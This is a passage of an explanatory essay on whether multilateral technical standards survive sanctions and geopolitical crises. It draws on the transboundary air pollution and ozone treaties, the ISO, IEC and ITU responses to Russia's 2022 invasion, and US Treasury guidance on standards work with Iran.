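# Durability of Multilateral Technical Standards Through Sanctions and Geopolitical Crises

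## Technical standards, soft law and what sanctions do to them

A technical standard is an agreed specification, test or procedure for building, operating or measuring something. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the fuel that ships may burn and how one telephone network passes a call to the next. Vatanparast, in *Internet Infrastructure and Global Politics*, traces their use in global governance to the telegraph of the late nineteenth century, which also helped create the international organisation as a new kind of institution.

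The durability of a standard is its capacity to keep working when the states that share it are at war, in open rivalry or under sanctions. Sanctions are legal restrictions on trade, finance, travel or services that the UN or individual states impose. Since the Cold War, some standards bodies have kept amending their rules through a crisis, while others have stopped making rules altogether. In other cases, the rules remained in place but only some members still followed them. Governments and companies have now begun to write standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and it is unclear how durable those standards will be.

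### Who writes standards

Three UN agencies set many multilateral technical standards: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Their members are states, which vote through government delegations. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards institutes, one for each country. Some of these institutes are part of government, and others, including the American member of ISO, are private. ISO (2026) describes an international standard as the result of an agreement between these member bodies.

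Private technical associations, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the protocols that carry internet traffic, are further from government. Vatanparast observes that such associations have gained a large role in governance, while the ITU has lost influence since the liberalisation of the 1990s. In shipping, private classification societies set technical rules for ships and certify them, often on behalf of governments. A government can directly instruct its delegation at the IMO but has less control over a company engineer in a drafting group. Its sanctions law still binds both the engineer and the employer.

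None of these bodies is neutral. Standards determine which technologies can connect to existing infrastructure, and countries have unequal access to the committees that write them. Vatanparast also uses the term "network power" to mean that anyone who wants access to a network must comply with its standards. This gives large players a reason to fight over the content of the standards. It may also help standards survive disputes between states, since a state that abandons a standard loses access to the network.

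### From voluntary standard to binding treaty

Lawyers distinguish hard law, which creates a legal duty, from soft law, which states or firms agree to follow without one. ISO and IEC standards are soft law. A manufacturer that ignores them breaks no international law, though it may break a national regulation or purchase contract that cites them. But the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and ISO/IEC (2026) say in their joint rulebook that their procedures safeguard the six principles the WTO uses to judge whether a standard is international.

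Guidelines are also soft law. IMO committees issue circulars that advise governments on how to interpret or apply a rule, and a government may depart from the advice.

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and the 1973 International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) each have a fairly brief body of articles and a long set of annexes, which contain the technical detail and bind the states that have accepted them. ICAO's annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention contain both "standards", which a state must apply unless it notifies ICAO that its own practice differs, and "recommended practices", which it need only try to follow.

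The international regimes for ship safety, ship pollution and civil aviation issue many guidelines, but they do so under binding treaties. The label "soft law" is therefore misleading for them, though people often apply it to all international technical standards because the content is technical and no international police force enforces it. If one of these regimes survives a war intact, that is weak evidence that voluntary rules would too.

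IMO's *Conventions*, the agency's own account of its treaties, states that IMO has no power to enforce them, even though they are binding. That duty falls mainly on the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Other countries normally accept the flag state's certificates, but under SOLAS an inspector in a foreign port may detain a ship on "clear grounds" that its condition does not match its papers. Lawyers call this second check port state control.

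### Consensus, voting and tacit acceptance

Under a strict consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting, so one hostile member can stop all decisions. The Arctic Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, both work this way.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, and they add that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists. It must hear objectors and try in good faith to resolve their complaint, but it may record the objection and carry on. A final draft later goes to a vote, and passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical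 comments are not counted. On paper, this excludes a purely political "no", although a determined government can probably find a technical objection to most drafts.

A lone opponent therefore cannot stop an ISO standard at the ballot, but new projects are more vulnerable. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve a project before it can start, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also name experts to do the drafting. A crisis that prevents experts from taking part could stop a project even if no member votes against it.

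Treaties had a slower procedure, which worked badly in the IMO's early years. An amendment used to enter into force only after a set share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but according to the IMO, none ever received enough acceptances. The amendments failed because too many governments neglected them, even without a political crisis. In 1974 governments wrote the changes into a new convention instead.

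Tacit acceptance reverses the burden. Once governments have adopted an amendment, it binds them after a set period unless enough of them object. For the technical annexes of MARPOL the usual sequence under Article 16 runs as follows:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO's Secretary-General circulates it at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
2. The parties present and voting adopt it by a two-thirds majority.
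3. The committee sets a date, at least ten months ahead, on which the amendment will count as accepted. Objections stop it only if they come from at least one-third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.
4. The amendment enters into force six months after that date.

The minimum time from adoption to entry into force is therefore sixteen months, and IMO gives 18 to 24 months as typical for its conventions. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.278(70)*, which required ships to report their fuel consumption, set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date and repeated the two thresholds. The procedure usually runs without controversy. For example, the University of Oregon's treaty database entry *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978* covers a change to the criteria for harmful packaged substances, to which no state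 had objected by the deadline of 1 September 2015.

Tacit acceptance helps rules last because a distracted or uncooperative government cannot hold one up by doing nothing. But the adoption vote in step 2 is as open to pressure as any other vote, and a handful of countries with very large ship registers could in principle block an amendment by themselves by reaching the tonnage threshold. When the committee adopts an annex amendment, it can also bring back the old procedure by requiring express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties with half the world's tonnage. Changes to the articles, and whole new annexes, always need express acceptance. A single party can also opt out of an annex amendment by declaration, and the others then treat it as a non-party for that amendment only. The amendment still binds the other parties, which is usually better for the regime than having no rule.

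### How a crisis reaches a standards body

A political crisis can affect a standards body through the exclusion of a member, bans on services and payments, visa refusals, a member's own obstruction or departure, or threats against states that vote for a rule. Of these, only exclusion requires the body itself to act.

*Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) examines how international organisations excluded Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Buscemi uses the term "non-participation" for measures by which an organisation denies a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation. These can be expulsion, suspension of all rights, an end to services, or the loss of only a few participation rights. She does not include lost elections, and classes states' refusal to support a Russian candidate as an unfriendly act. Russia's failure to keep its seat on ICAO's Council in 2022 seems to be an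 example. Denying Russia the seat needed no special legal ground, and Russia remained a member of ICAO.

Excluding or suspending a member requires a legal basis. An organisation that suspends a member under its own rules acts lawfully, but many technical bodies have no such rule, or have one only for members that fail to pay. The table in Buscemi's *Outcasting the Aggressor* covers thirteen organisations that took public measures between 24 February and 20 June 2022. For five of them she found no specific provision, including the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, the Danube Commission and the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. The telecommunications conference still suspended Russia and Belarus, by 34 votes to none. The marine science council suspended Russia by 18 votes to 1, although its convention lets members lose rights only for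 unpaid contributions. The table does not include ICAO, the IMO or the ITU.

Buscemi considers three arguments that such measures could still be lawful. The first is that a power to suspend a member completely may include the smaller power to suspend some of its rights, but this does not help where the charter does not provide for suspension. The second relies on the law of treaties, which lets parties suspend a treaty after a material breach. However, it is far from obvious that an invasion breaches a convention on marine science, and the measures were meant to pressure Russia rather than to restore a balance within that treaty. The third relies on the law of countermeasures, which permits otherwise unlawful acts in response to another's unlawful act. The UN's International Law Commission would allow an organisation to use countermeasures against a member only if they are consistent with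 the organisation's rules and no other appropriate means exist.

Buscemi thinks that general international law can fill the gap, especially for technical bodies with old and rudimentary charters. She admits that organisations which moved so quickly may not have tried other means first. None of the organisations called its measure a countermeasure, and Russia had no formal procedure for challenging the decisions. Practice is mixed, and she cites a 1982 opinion in which the ITU's legal adviser rejected penalties outside the organisation's rules. The likely vote is a better guide than the charter to whether a technical body can exclude a government.

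States that are suspended from an organisation also tend to leave it. Russia left the World Tourism Organization, the UN Human Rights Council and the Council of Europe around the time of its suspension from each. A state that leaves saves face at home, as Buscemi notes, and the organisation loses whatever influence it had over that state. This loss matters more for a body concerned with ships or aircraft, because the former member's ships and aircraft still operate alongside everyone else's.

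Bans on services and payments operate from outside the standards body, because a sanctions law binds the people and firms within reach of the government that passed it. A standards body may therefore keep a sanctioned country as a member while a bank refuses to transfer the country's dues or a classification society has to stop inspecting its ships. Dues also matter to the standards bodies, since they pay for most of the work of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva.

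When a member's delegates are refused visas, the member keeps its legal rights but can make much less use of them, because delegates settle a good deal of technical wording in person. Remote access partly makes up for this, and ISO/IEC tell their committees to offer it at face-to-face meetings as far as possible, mainly to save money.

A member can also do the damage itself by walking out or blocking. The harm from blocking depends almost entirely on the voting rule. Under strict consensus, a single member can halt the work, while under ISO's rules it needs allies holding more than a quarter of the votes.

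Threats against voting states are the newest of these channels to draw wide attention, after the United States in 2025 threatened governments that supported the IMO's shipping emissions rules. States face this pressure because they vote for a rule, even though they have broken none.

### Five tests of durability

Because a crisis can arrive by such different routes, "did the standard survive?" is too coarse a question. It breaks down into five:

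- Do members stay?
- Do they still make rules?
- Do they still exchange information?
- Do states and firms still follow the rules?
- Does anyone still check compliance?

Suppose six neighbouring countries share a brake standard for railway freight wagons, which a joint commission maintains by strict consensus. One of the six invades another. No country leaves the commission, and its secretariat still circulates reports of brake failures. Workshops in all six countries keep fitting the standard brake, because a wagon without it cannot join a foreign train. But the invaded country now vetoes every proposal for as long as the invader has a seat, so the text of the standard stays unchanged. The commission's inspectors can no longer get visas to visit the invader's depots.

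The brake standard passes on membership, information and use, but fails on rule-making and checking. The failure on checking also puts the pass on use in doubt, because after a year or two nobody outside the invader's railway knows whether its workshops still fit the proper parts.

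## Ozone and air pollution agreements from the Cold War to today

In November 1979, 34 governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. The convention began as a response to acid rain, which forms when sulphur and nitrogen compounds from power stations and factories mix with moisture in the air, often far from their source. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both agreements included countries from both sides of the Cold War and outlasted it, but the evidence that the rules changed what states did is much stronger for ozone than for sulphur.

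### Why East and West signed a treaty on acid rain

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén linked the growing acidity of Scandinavian rain and lakes to sulphur emissions across Europe. Other Western governments were reluctant to believe him. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd et al., 2019) reports that most delegates on an OECD committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would cure. They agreed to investigate only after the Swedish delegate pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then measured and modelled the movement of sulphur over Western Europe, and in 1977 the OECD concluded that the air in any European country was measurably affected by emissions from others.

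A Western project could not deal with sulphur from the East, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to take part. Valentin Sokolovsky, who was involved on the Soviet side, explains them in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, eds., 2004), a history of the convention by people who worked on it. In 1976 Moscow proposed a series of high-level conferences to carry out the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East-West accord on security and cooperation. Several Western governments, citing Soviet human rights violations, dismissed the idea as propaganda. Soviet experts then looked for a subject the West would find harder to refuse and chose acid rain. A Soviet institute had estimated that several times more acid blew into the European part of the country than blew out of it to the west, and that the damage to farming exceeded $150 million a year.

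In 1978, Norway and the Soviet Union agreed that Norway would secure the support of the other Nordic countries and the Soviet Union that of the socialist states. Norway would present the proposal because the EEC countries were hostile to Soviet proposals. Britain, France and West Germany resisted, and the British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders. At the end of 1978, the first results from a new European monitoring programme contradicted the British position, and Denmark broke with the other EEC countries.

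This is a participant's account, and the book's introduction concedes that its authors may not be impartial. But Sokolovsky does not flatter his own government, which he says wanted a conference first and chose the pollutant afterwards. The preamble to the United Nations' *Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* supports him, since it refers repeatedly to the Helsinki Final Act. The Nordic countries wanted less sulphur and Moscow wanted a diplomatic success. One text could serve both, but it required very little as a result. The convention was legally binding, but its central duty was hardly stricter than a guideline. Parties promised to try to limit air pollution and to reduce it as far as possible, with no figures or dates.

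### How the monitoring programme works

The monitoring programme, EMEP, started in 1977, two years before the convention. The historian Rothschild (2016) calls EMEP the first concrete collaboration between the communist and capitalist blocs after the Helsinki accords. She also argues that worries about national security and sharing data with the enemy shaped the network.

CleanTechnica's *The Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You've Never Heard Of* (2020) lists EMEP's tasks as collecting emission data, measuring the quality of air and rain, and modelling how pollutants travel and where they land. In outline, they fit together like this:

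1. Each government reports how much of a pollutant its territory emits.
2. Stations in many countries measure the pollutant in air and rain.
3. A computer model uses weather data to carry the reported emissions downwind and calculates how much falls where.
4. Scientists compare the calculated values with the measured ones.

The result is a table with a row for every country that emits and a column for every country that receives. The scientists on the OECD project called such tables "blame matrices". For sulphur the arithmetic is close to linear. If *E<sub>i</sub>* is what country *i* emits and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of it that lands in country *j*, then the deposition in country *j* is

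*D<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>E<sub>i</sub>* + *B<sub>j</sub>*

where *B<sub>j</sub>* is background sulphur that the model cannot assign to anyone. The shares *a<sub>ij</sub>* depend on the wind and on where in a country the chimneys stand.

This design suits states that distrust each other. If a government greatly misreported its sulphur emissions, the values calculated from its report would differ from those measured downwind in neighbouring countries, although a small misreport could fall within the model's error. EMEP also placed one modelling centre in Oslo and another in Moscow, so neither bloc had to accept calculations that only the other side could make.

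The parties gave EMEP its own source of money in their first protocol, signed in 1984, which set no emission limits and only shared out the programme's costs. The work still depended on national research budgets, and some countries paid a disproportionate share, according to the introduction to *Clearing the Air*.

### The 1985 sulphur protocol

East–West relations were poor in the early 1980s. According to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Moscow boycotted preparatory work for a June 1984 conference on air pollution in Munich. Yet both the Soviet Union and the United States attended with their allies. Participants asked for an agreement on sulphur, and governments concluded one in Helsinki in July 1985.

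The main rule, Article 2 of the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985), required the parties to reduce their annual sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Each party had to report its emissions every year and explain how it had calculated them. EMEP had to calculate the cross-border flows before each annual meeting, and the flux option would have been unworkable without these calculations.

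A large country could comply with a smaller total cut by choosing to reduce its cross-border flux instead of its emissions. Suppose a state emits 100 units of sulphur, 40 from its western provinces and 60 from its eastern ones. Half of the western sulphur crosses the border and none of the eastern sulphur does, so the flux is 20 units. If the state cuts western emissions by 30 per cent, the flux falls to 14 units and the state has complied, though its total emissions have fallen by only 12 per cent. The Soviet Union, with much of its industry far from its western border, stood to gain more from this option than any other signatory. Its neighbours got the same reduction in incoming sulphur either way, which is presumably why they could accept the option.

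Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, lists 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union, both German states, Czechoslovakia, France and Canada, but not the United States, Britain or Poland. The split over the protocol therefore did not follow the Cold War divide. The Soviet Union ratified it in September 1986, before West Germany, and it entered into force a year later. A British minister had complained in the House of Lords that the 1980 baseline took no account of what Britain had done before then (Hansard, 1985). Britain aimed for a 30 per cent cut of its own by the end of the 1990s, which would bring its total reduction since 1970 to 47 per cent.

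### Did the protocol change behaviour?

InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, reports that all 21 parties met the protocol's target, that together they cut sulphur emissions by more than half between 1980 and 1993, and that eleven cut by at least 60 per cent. It credits the protocol with these cuts, but the target may have been easy to meet. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster, 2010), a student paper that relies on earlier legal research for the figures, says that ten countries had already beaten the goal by 1985 and 13 by the time the protocol took effect.

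In Eastern Europe, emissions fell later and for a different reason. Grennfelt and colleagues find that progress there was very slow during the 1980s, even in countries that had signed, and that emissions fell substantially only after the communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990. The Soviet case is harder to judge because the flux option meant that Moscow did not have to cut its total emissions to comply. The industrial collapse came three years before the deadline, so it is hard to tell from the cuts whether these governments would have kept an expensive promise.

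Economists disagree about what Western Europe's emissions would have been without the protocol. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, compared ratifiers with other countries in a panel of 30 European states from 1960 to 2002. They allowed each country its own curved trend over time and found no significant effect. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that this method would hide a treaty's effect. If a country cuts emissions faster because of a treaty, the curve fitted to its emissions follows those cuts, leaving little to attribute to the treaty.

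Isaksen instead compared each country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol. Isaksen chose the weights so that the mix closely tracked the real country before the treaty. The estimated effect in any later year is the gap between the two. With 1980 as the starting point, sulphur emissions were 23 per cent below those of the twins after five years and 22 per cent below after ten. For the later protocols on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, the estimated reductions were 18 and 20 per cent after ten years.

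The sulphur result depends heavily on the starting date. When Isaksen moves it to 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect becomes small and statistically insignificant. She thinks governments had acted early because the 1979 convention already targeted sulphur and they expected a binding target. She acknowledges that the countries that chose to ratify may have been those whose emissions were already falling. Matching the trends before 1980 weakens that objection but does not remove it, since a domestic decision around 1980 to build nuclear plants would produce the same gap. Her sample excludes Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the former Soviet states because their economies changed too abruptly for a comparison.

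The convention and its shared data probably brought forward some emission cuts in the West, while the 30 per cent rule mostly recorded decisions governments had already made. Damage at home seems to have mattered more than the legal text. West Germany had opposed the convention in 1978, but it acted almost at once after the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned in 1980 that acid was threatening European forests. Nobody has shown that the protocol restrained the Soviet bloc. The tense 1980s are good evidence that rivals will keep meeting, measuring and making rules together, but not that they will bear serious costs to follow those rules.

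### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required much more of its members. It controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and related chemicals such as the halons in fire extinguishers. Both superpowers had joined by the end of 1988. In one concession to Soviet central planning, negotiators let a country add to its baseline the output of factories already under construction and written into national law.

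The biggest producers also had a commercial reason to accept limits. CFCs were cheap chemicals that many firms could make. DuPont, the American company that led the market, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, after years of opposition. A worldwide limit would create demand for more expensive substitutes, which only a few advanced firms could develop. It would also spare American companies the risk of strict rules at home that their European competitors did not face. Substitutes were not ready in 1987, so DuPont was taking a risk, but the treaty made it much more likely to pay off. The owners of coal-fired power stations had no similar prospect of profit, because removing sulphur only added to their costs.

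From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could no longer import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later rules restricted exports of CFCs to those countries and imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that proved they met the treaty's limits were exempt. Others lost suppliers and customers, and lost more with each new member. The restrictions reversed the usual incentive in environmental treaties, where a country that stays out benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing.

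The parties can also use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, without new ratification. They must first seek consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN notifies them. A party cannot opt out by objecting, as it can under the tacit acceptance procedure that IMO uses for ship pollution. The original treaty only required countries to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, but governments soon tightened this. An adjustment in 1990 required a full phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

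Standing panels of experts advise the parties on what they can achieve. Scientists assess the ozone layer at least every four years, and a technology panel, with many members from industry, reports on which uses have workable substitutes. These members' companies know the most about the substitutes but also profit from them, so their advice has an obvious bias. But a company that claims a substitute is impossible may be on the panel with a competitor that sells one.

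The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries financial help and ten extra years to comply with its limits. The Multilateral Fund, which governments created in 1990, pays these countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on its executive committee, so the donors cannot decide alone.

When a party does not meet its obligations, that party, another party or the secretariat can bring the case to an Implementation Committee of ten states. The committee works out a plan with the government concerned and recommends to the full meeting of the parties how to respond. The response may be help, a warning, or suspension of treaty rights, including trade rights.

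### Russia's breach in the 1990s

Russia was the hardest early test of this procedure. It had inherited nearly all of the Soviet Union's CFC production, and in 1995 it announced that it could not stop production by the 1 January 1996 deadline. The Implementation Committee treated the announcement as a self-report. In December 1995, over Russia's objections, the parties made international aid conditional on a phase-out plan and regular data, and limited Russian exports of the chemicals largely to other former Soviet states.

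The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could not pay for Russia's CFC phase-out because the treaty does not class Russia as a developing country. The Global Environment Facility, another international fund, paid for factories to convert to other chemicals. A group of donor governments then offered money through the World Bank to close the plants that made CFCs. The cost was tens of millions of dollars. Russia accepted a new deadline in 2000 and stopped CFC production that December. By 2002, the parties to the treaty had recorded its return to compliance.

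Russia's breach lasted about five years, during which smugglers sold Russian CFCs in Western markets. Expelling Russia would still have been worse for the treaty, since the factories would have kept running. But circumstances were favourable, because Russia in the 1990s wanted Western loans and goodwill and the factories were worth little. Donors would struggle to repeat the arrangement today, if only because the World Bank stopped its programmes in Russia in March 2022.

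### The CFC-11 emissions from China

The next large breach came to light without any confession. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow insulating foam, and by 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing it. The amount in the air falls slowly, because the gas survives for about 50 years and still leaks from old foam. This makes it possible to calculate emissions without asking any government. If *M* is the total mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and *τ* is its average lifetime, then emissions *E* must equal

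*E* = *dM/dt* + *M/τ*

The first term is the measured change in the gas's mass, which is negative while it declines, and the second is the amount the atmosphere destroys each year. If the decline slows and the gas's lifetime has not changed, someone is emitting more.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 concentrations at remote sites around the world had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then at about half that rate. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could explain part of the slowdown, and the team's more detailed models suggested that the rise in emissions might be as little as half that size. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which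 also pointed to new emissions, as did measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial pollutants.

Remote stations can show that emissions have risen, but they cannot locate the source well. A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol therefore used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which receive polluted air from the Asian mainland. The team used weather models to trace the path of the air behind each spike in concentration, then calculated which pattern of emissions best fitted all the measurements. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest of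 the global rise remains unexplained, partly because no station was close enough to detect emissions from large parts of the world.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified a likely cause when it reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders.

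Montzka's team found that global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000), or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019. That brought them back to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to the 2008–2012 average. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed a matching fall in emissions from eastern China.

The United States and China were in a trade war during this period, having begun to impose tariffs on each other in July 2018, two months after the first paper appeared. Although an American government agency had produced the first evidence, China did not leave the treaty or stop cooperating with it. Scientists could not tell from the measurements which factory was at fault, but Japanese, South Korean, British and Australian researchers also worked on them, so Beijing could not easily present the finding as an American attack. Cooperation was also easier for Beijing because the culprits were small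 private firms breaking Chinese law. A state-owned industry of strategic value would have been a harder case. The parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity, inspections and the threat of embarrassment all came at the same time, so it is impossible to say which had the most effect.

### Where the two regimes stand

The air pollution convention had 51 parties by 2019, according to Grennfelt and colleagues, and European sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by 80 per cent or more from their peak. The United States and Russia both belong to the convention but have joined different sets of its protocols. Isaksen's list of ratifications shows that the United States never joined the 1985 sulphur protocol but did join the broader Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which sets national ceilings for several pollutants. Russia is bound by the 1985 protocol but never signed the Gothenburg one.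 This loose structure helps to keep members in, but it leaves some of them with few obligations.

Every UN member state belongs to the Montreal Protocol. Its most recent major extension, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, requires cuts in the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs because they spare the ozone layer but which warm the climate. Despite their rivalry, Russia accepted these new obligations in 2020, China in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The US withdrawals of January 2026 seem to have included neither agreement.

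Funding is more vulnerable because the Multilateral Fund depends on new pledges every three years. A donor can reduce its contribution and remain a full member of the treaty with voting rights, but doing so weakens the incentive that brought many developing countries in. Donors agreed to provide $965 million for 2024–2026, the largest amount in the fund's history. The United States has traditionally been the biggest contributor, with a share of up to 22 per cent.

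## Industrial and telecommunications standards under sanctions

Engineers from hostile states have long sat on the same industrial standards committees. The Soviet Union was a founding member of ISO, which grew out of a meeting of 25 countries in London in 1946. Soviet and Russian representatives have held the ISO presidency three times, according to the Russian Standardization Institute's *International organization for standardization celebrates 75 years* (2022). A Soviet engineer also led the IEC in the mid-1970s.

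Countries that worked on the same committees did not always agree on a standard. In 1965 and 1966, European governments tried to choose a single colour television system through an ITU committee. France and the Soviet Union backed the French system, SECAM, while West Germany and most of Western Europe preferred the German one, PAL. The talks failed, and Europe adopted both. East Germans who watched West German colour programmes on an ordinary SECAM set saw them in black and white.

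### How the standards bodies responded to the 2022 invasion

On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian Standardization Institute reported that Russia was a full participant in 588 of ISO's 763 committees and an observer in another 112. It led only 11 ISO bodies.

ISO's first measure applied only to work led by Russia. In *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*, Mujica (2022) told members on 8 March that all technical meetings under Russian leadership were on hold until further notice and that the Russian member had agreed. If Russia still led the same 11 bodies, the measure affected about one committee in seventy. Russian experts could still attend the others.

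The IEC reached a similar arrangement. Its secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, wrote in a letter that circulated with Mujica's that the Russian national committee had agreed to suspend the committee work it led. He called the IEC an open and neutral platform and said he expected its activities to continue as far as possible.

Because Russia agreed to the postponements, neither organisation had to find a legal basis for suspending a member. Neither explained why Russia had agreed. It may have thought a few postponed meetings were worth accepting to keep its membership when other organisations were suspending it outright.

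CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, went much further and suspended cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian standards institutes and with the Euro-Asian Interstate Council, the regional standards body of former Soviet states. Experts from these organisations lost access to documents and drafting systems, and joint pilot projects on lifts and lighting stopped. CEN and CENELEC also told committee officers to remove any Russian or Belarusian experts taking part informally.

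Ukraine's membership in the regional council complicated the break with it. CEN and CENELEC had to clarify that six of the council's members, including Ukraine, Armenia and Kazakhstan, had separate agreements with them and could still send experts.

CEN and CENELEC could cut ties with Russia more easily because it was only a partner, not a member they had to suspend. They also presented the decision as following EU measures of 28 February and 2 March. But the separation was incomplete, because CEN has an agreement with ISO under which ISO can lead the drafting of a text that both then adopt, and CENELEC has a similar one with the IEC. A Russian expert who could no longer take part in a European committee might still comment on the same standard at ISO.

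The ITU's standards assembly met in Geneva in March 2022 to appoint the chairs and vice-chairs of its study groups, which draft recommendations for telephone and data networks. Delegates normally approve the list without controversy, but Ukraine's delegation asked them to reject every Russian candidate. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia agreed, while China, Cuba, Belarus and Mozambique objected. Without a consensus, the assembly held a secret ballot. Communications Daily's *Russian Defeat at ITU Sector Plenary Seen Reflecting Ukraine Outrage* reported that 53 countries voted to exclude the Russians, 19 voted against and 28 abstained. The 53 countries were a clear majority of the votes cast, but little more than a quarter of the ITU's 193 members.

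Russia kept its membership and its right to submit proposals, and its delegates said they would keep working in the study groups. In Buscemi's classification, this was closer to a lost election than a suspension. Observers disagreed about how much Russia had lost. David Gross, a former American official, told Communications Daily that chairs lead the studies for four years and can shape the results, while the telecoms consultant John Strand expected little practical effect.

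Russia suffered a heavier defeat that September, when the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin won the election for ITU secretary-general by 139 votes to 25. Her Russian opponent, Rashid Ismailov, was a former deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei, according to Axios' *Another potential casualty of Ukraine war*.

Russian officials described their position at ISO and the IEC as almost unchanged. Anton Shalaev, head of the Russian standards agency Rosstandart, led a delegation to ISO's general assembly in Abu Dhabi in September 2022. He said that Russia had full access to all standards, that its experts could join the drafting online, and that it had kept its rights to chair committees and run their secretariats (Russian Standardization Institute, 2022).

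Shalaev's account does not strictly contradict the letters from ISO and the IEC, because a country can keep the right to chair a committee that is not meeting. He also claimed that the number of Russian-led drafts was growing, but the only figure in the institute's report is from 2021, before the invasion, when ISO and the IEC adopted four Russian-initiated standards. The institute presented this as a post-Soviet record, although ISO alone publishes more than a thousand standards a year.

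ISO and the IEC do not appear to have expelled or suspended Russia since then, though the evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. A deputy head of the Russian Standardization Institute took part in a joint IEC and ISO conference in Switzerland in December 2024. In an undated list on its website, the institute claims three international secretariats, for electrotechnical terminology, amusement rides and crane testing methods. It is unclear whether all the Russian-led committees have resumed meetings.

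Russia is also not among the 20 countries on ISO's governing council in 2026, which are listed in *第130回 ISO理事会 報告* (Noda, 2026). It joined the council in 2005, and in 2019 it won a seat on the board that manages ISO's technical work. The war may not be the reason for its absence, since only six countries hold permanent seats.

### The US Treasury guidance on standards work

American engineers could stay in meetings with Russians because of legal guidance that the US Treasury had first issued about Iran. According to ISO's *Summary*, members of some ISO committees, particularly in oil and gas, began to worry in 2011 that their work broke US sanctions. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Says Participation in ISO with Iran Doesn't Violate U.S. Sanctions* reports that American companies wanted to know whether they could sit on the same committees as Iranian ones. The sanctions barred Americans from supplying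 services as well as goods to Iran, and helping an Iranian engineer improve a technical document could count as a service.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, put the question to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions. OFAC replied on 15 August 2012 that work on ISO and IEC standards did not violate its rules. ANSI (2016) gives the two grounds for this answer:

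- US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", such as books and other publications.
- Where the exemption does not apply, a general licence allows Americans to collaborate on creating and improving written publications. A general licence is a standing permission that nobody has to apply for.

Each ground had a weakness. Congress created the exemption in 1988 to stop presidents from blocking the flow of books, films and news, but OFAC's regulations limit it to works that already exist, and a draft standard is unfinished. The publishing licence covers unfinished texts, but in the Iran regulations it excludes dealings with the Iranian government. Many national standards institutes are government agencies.

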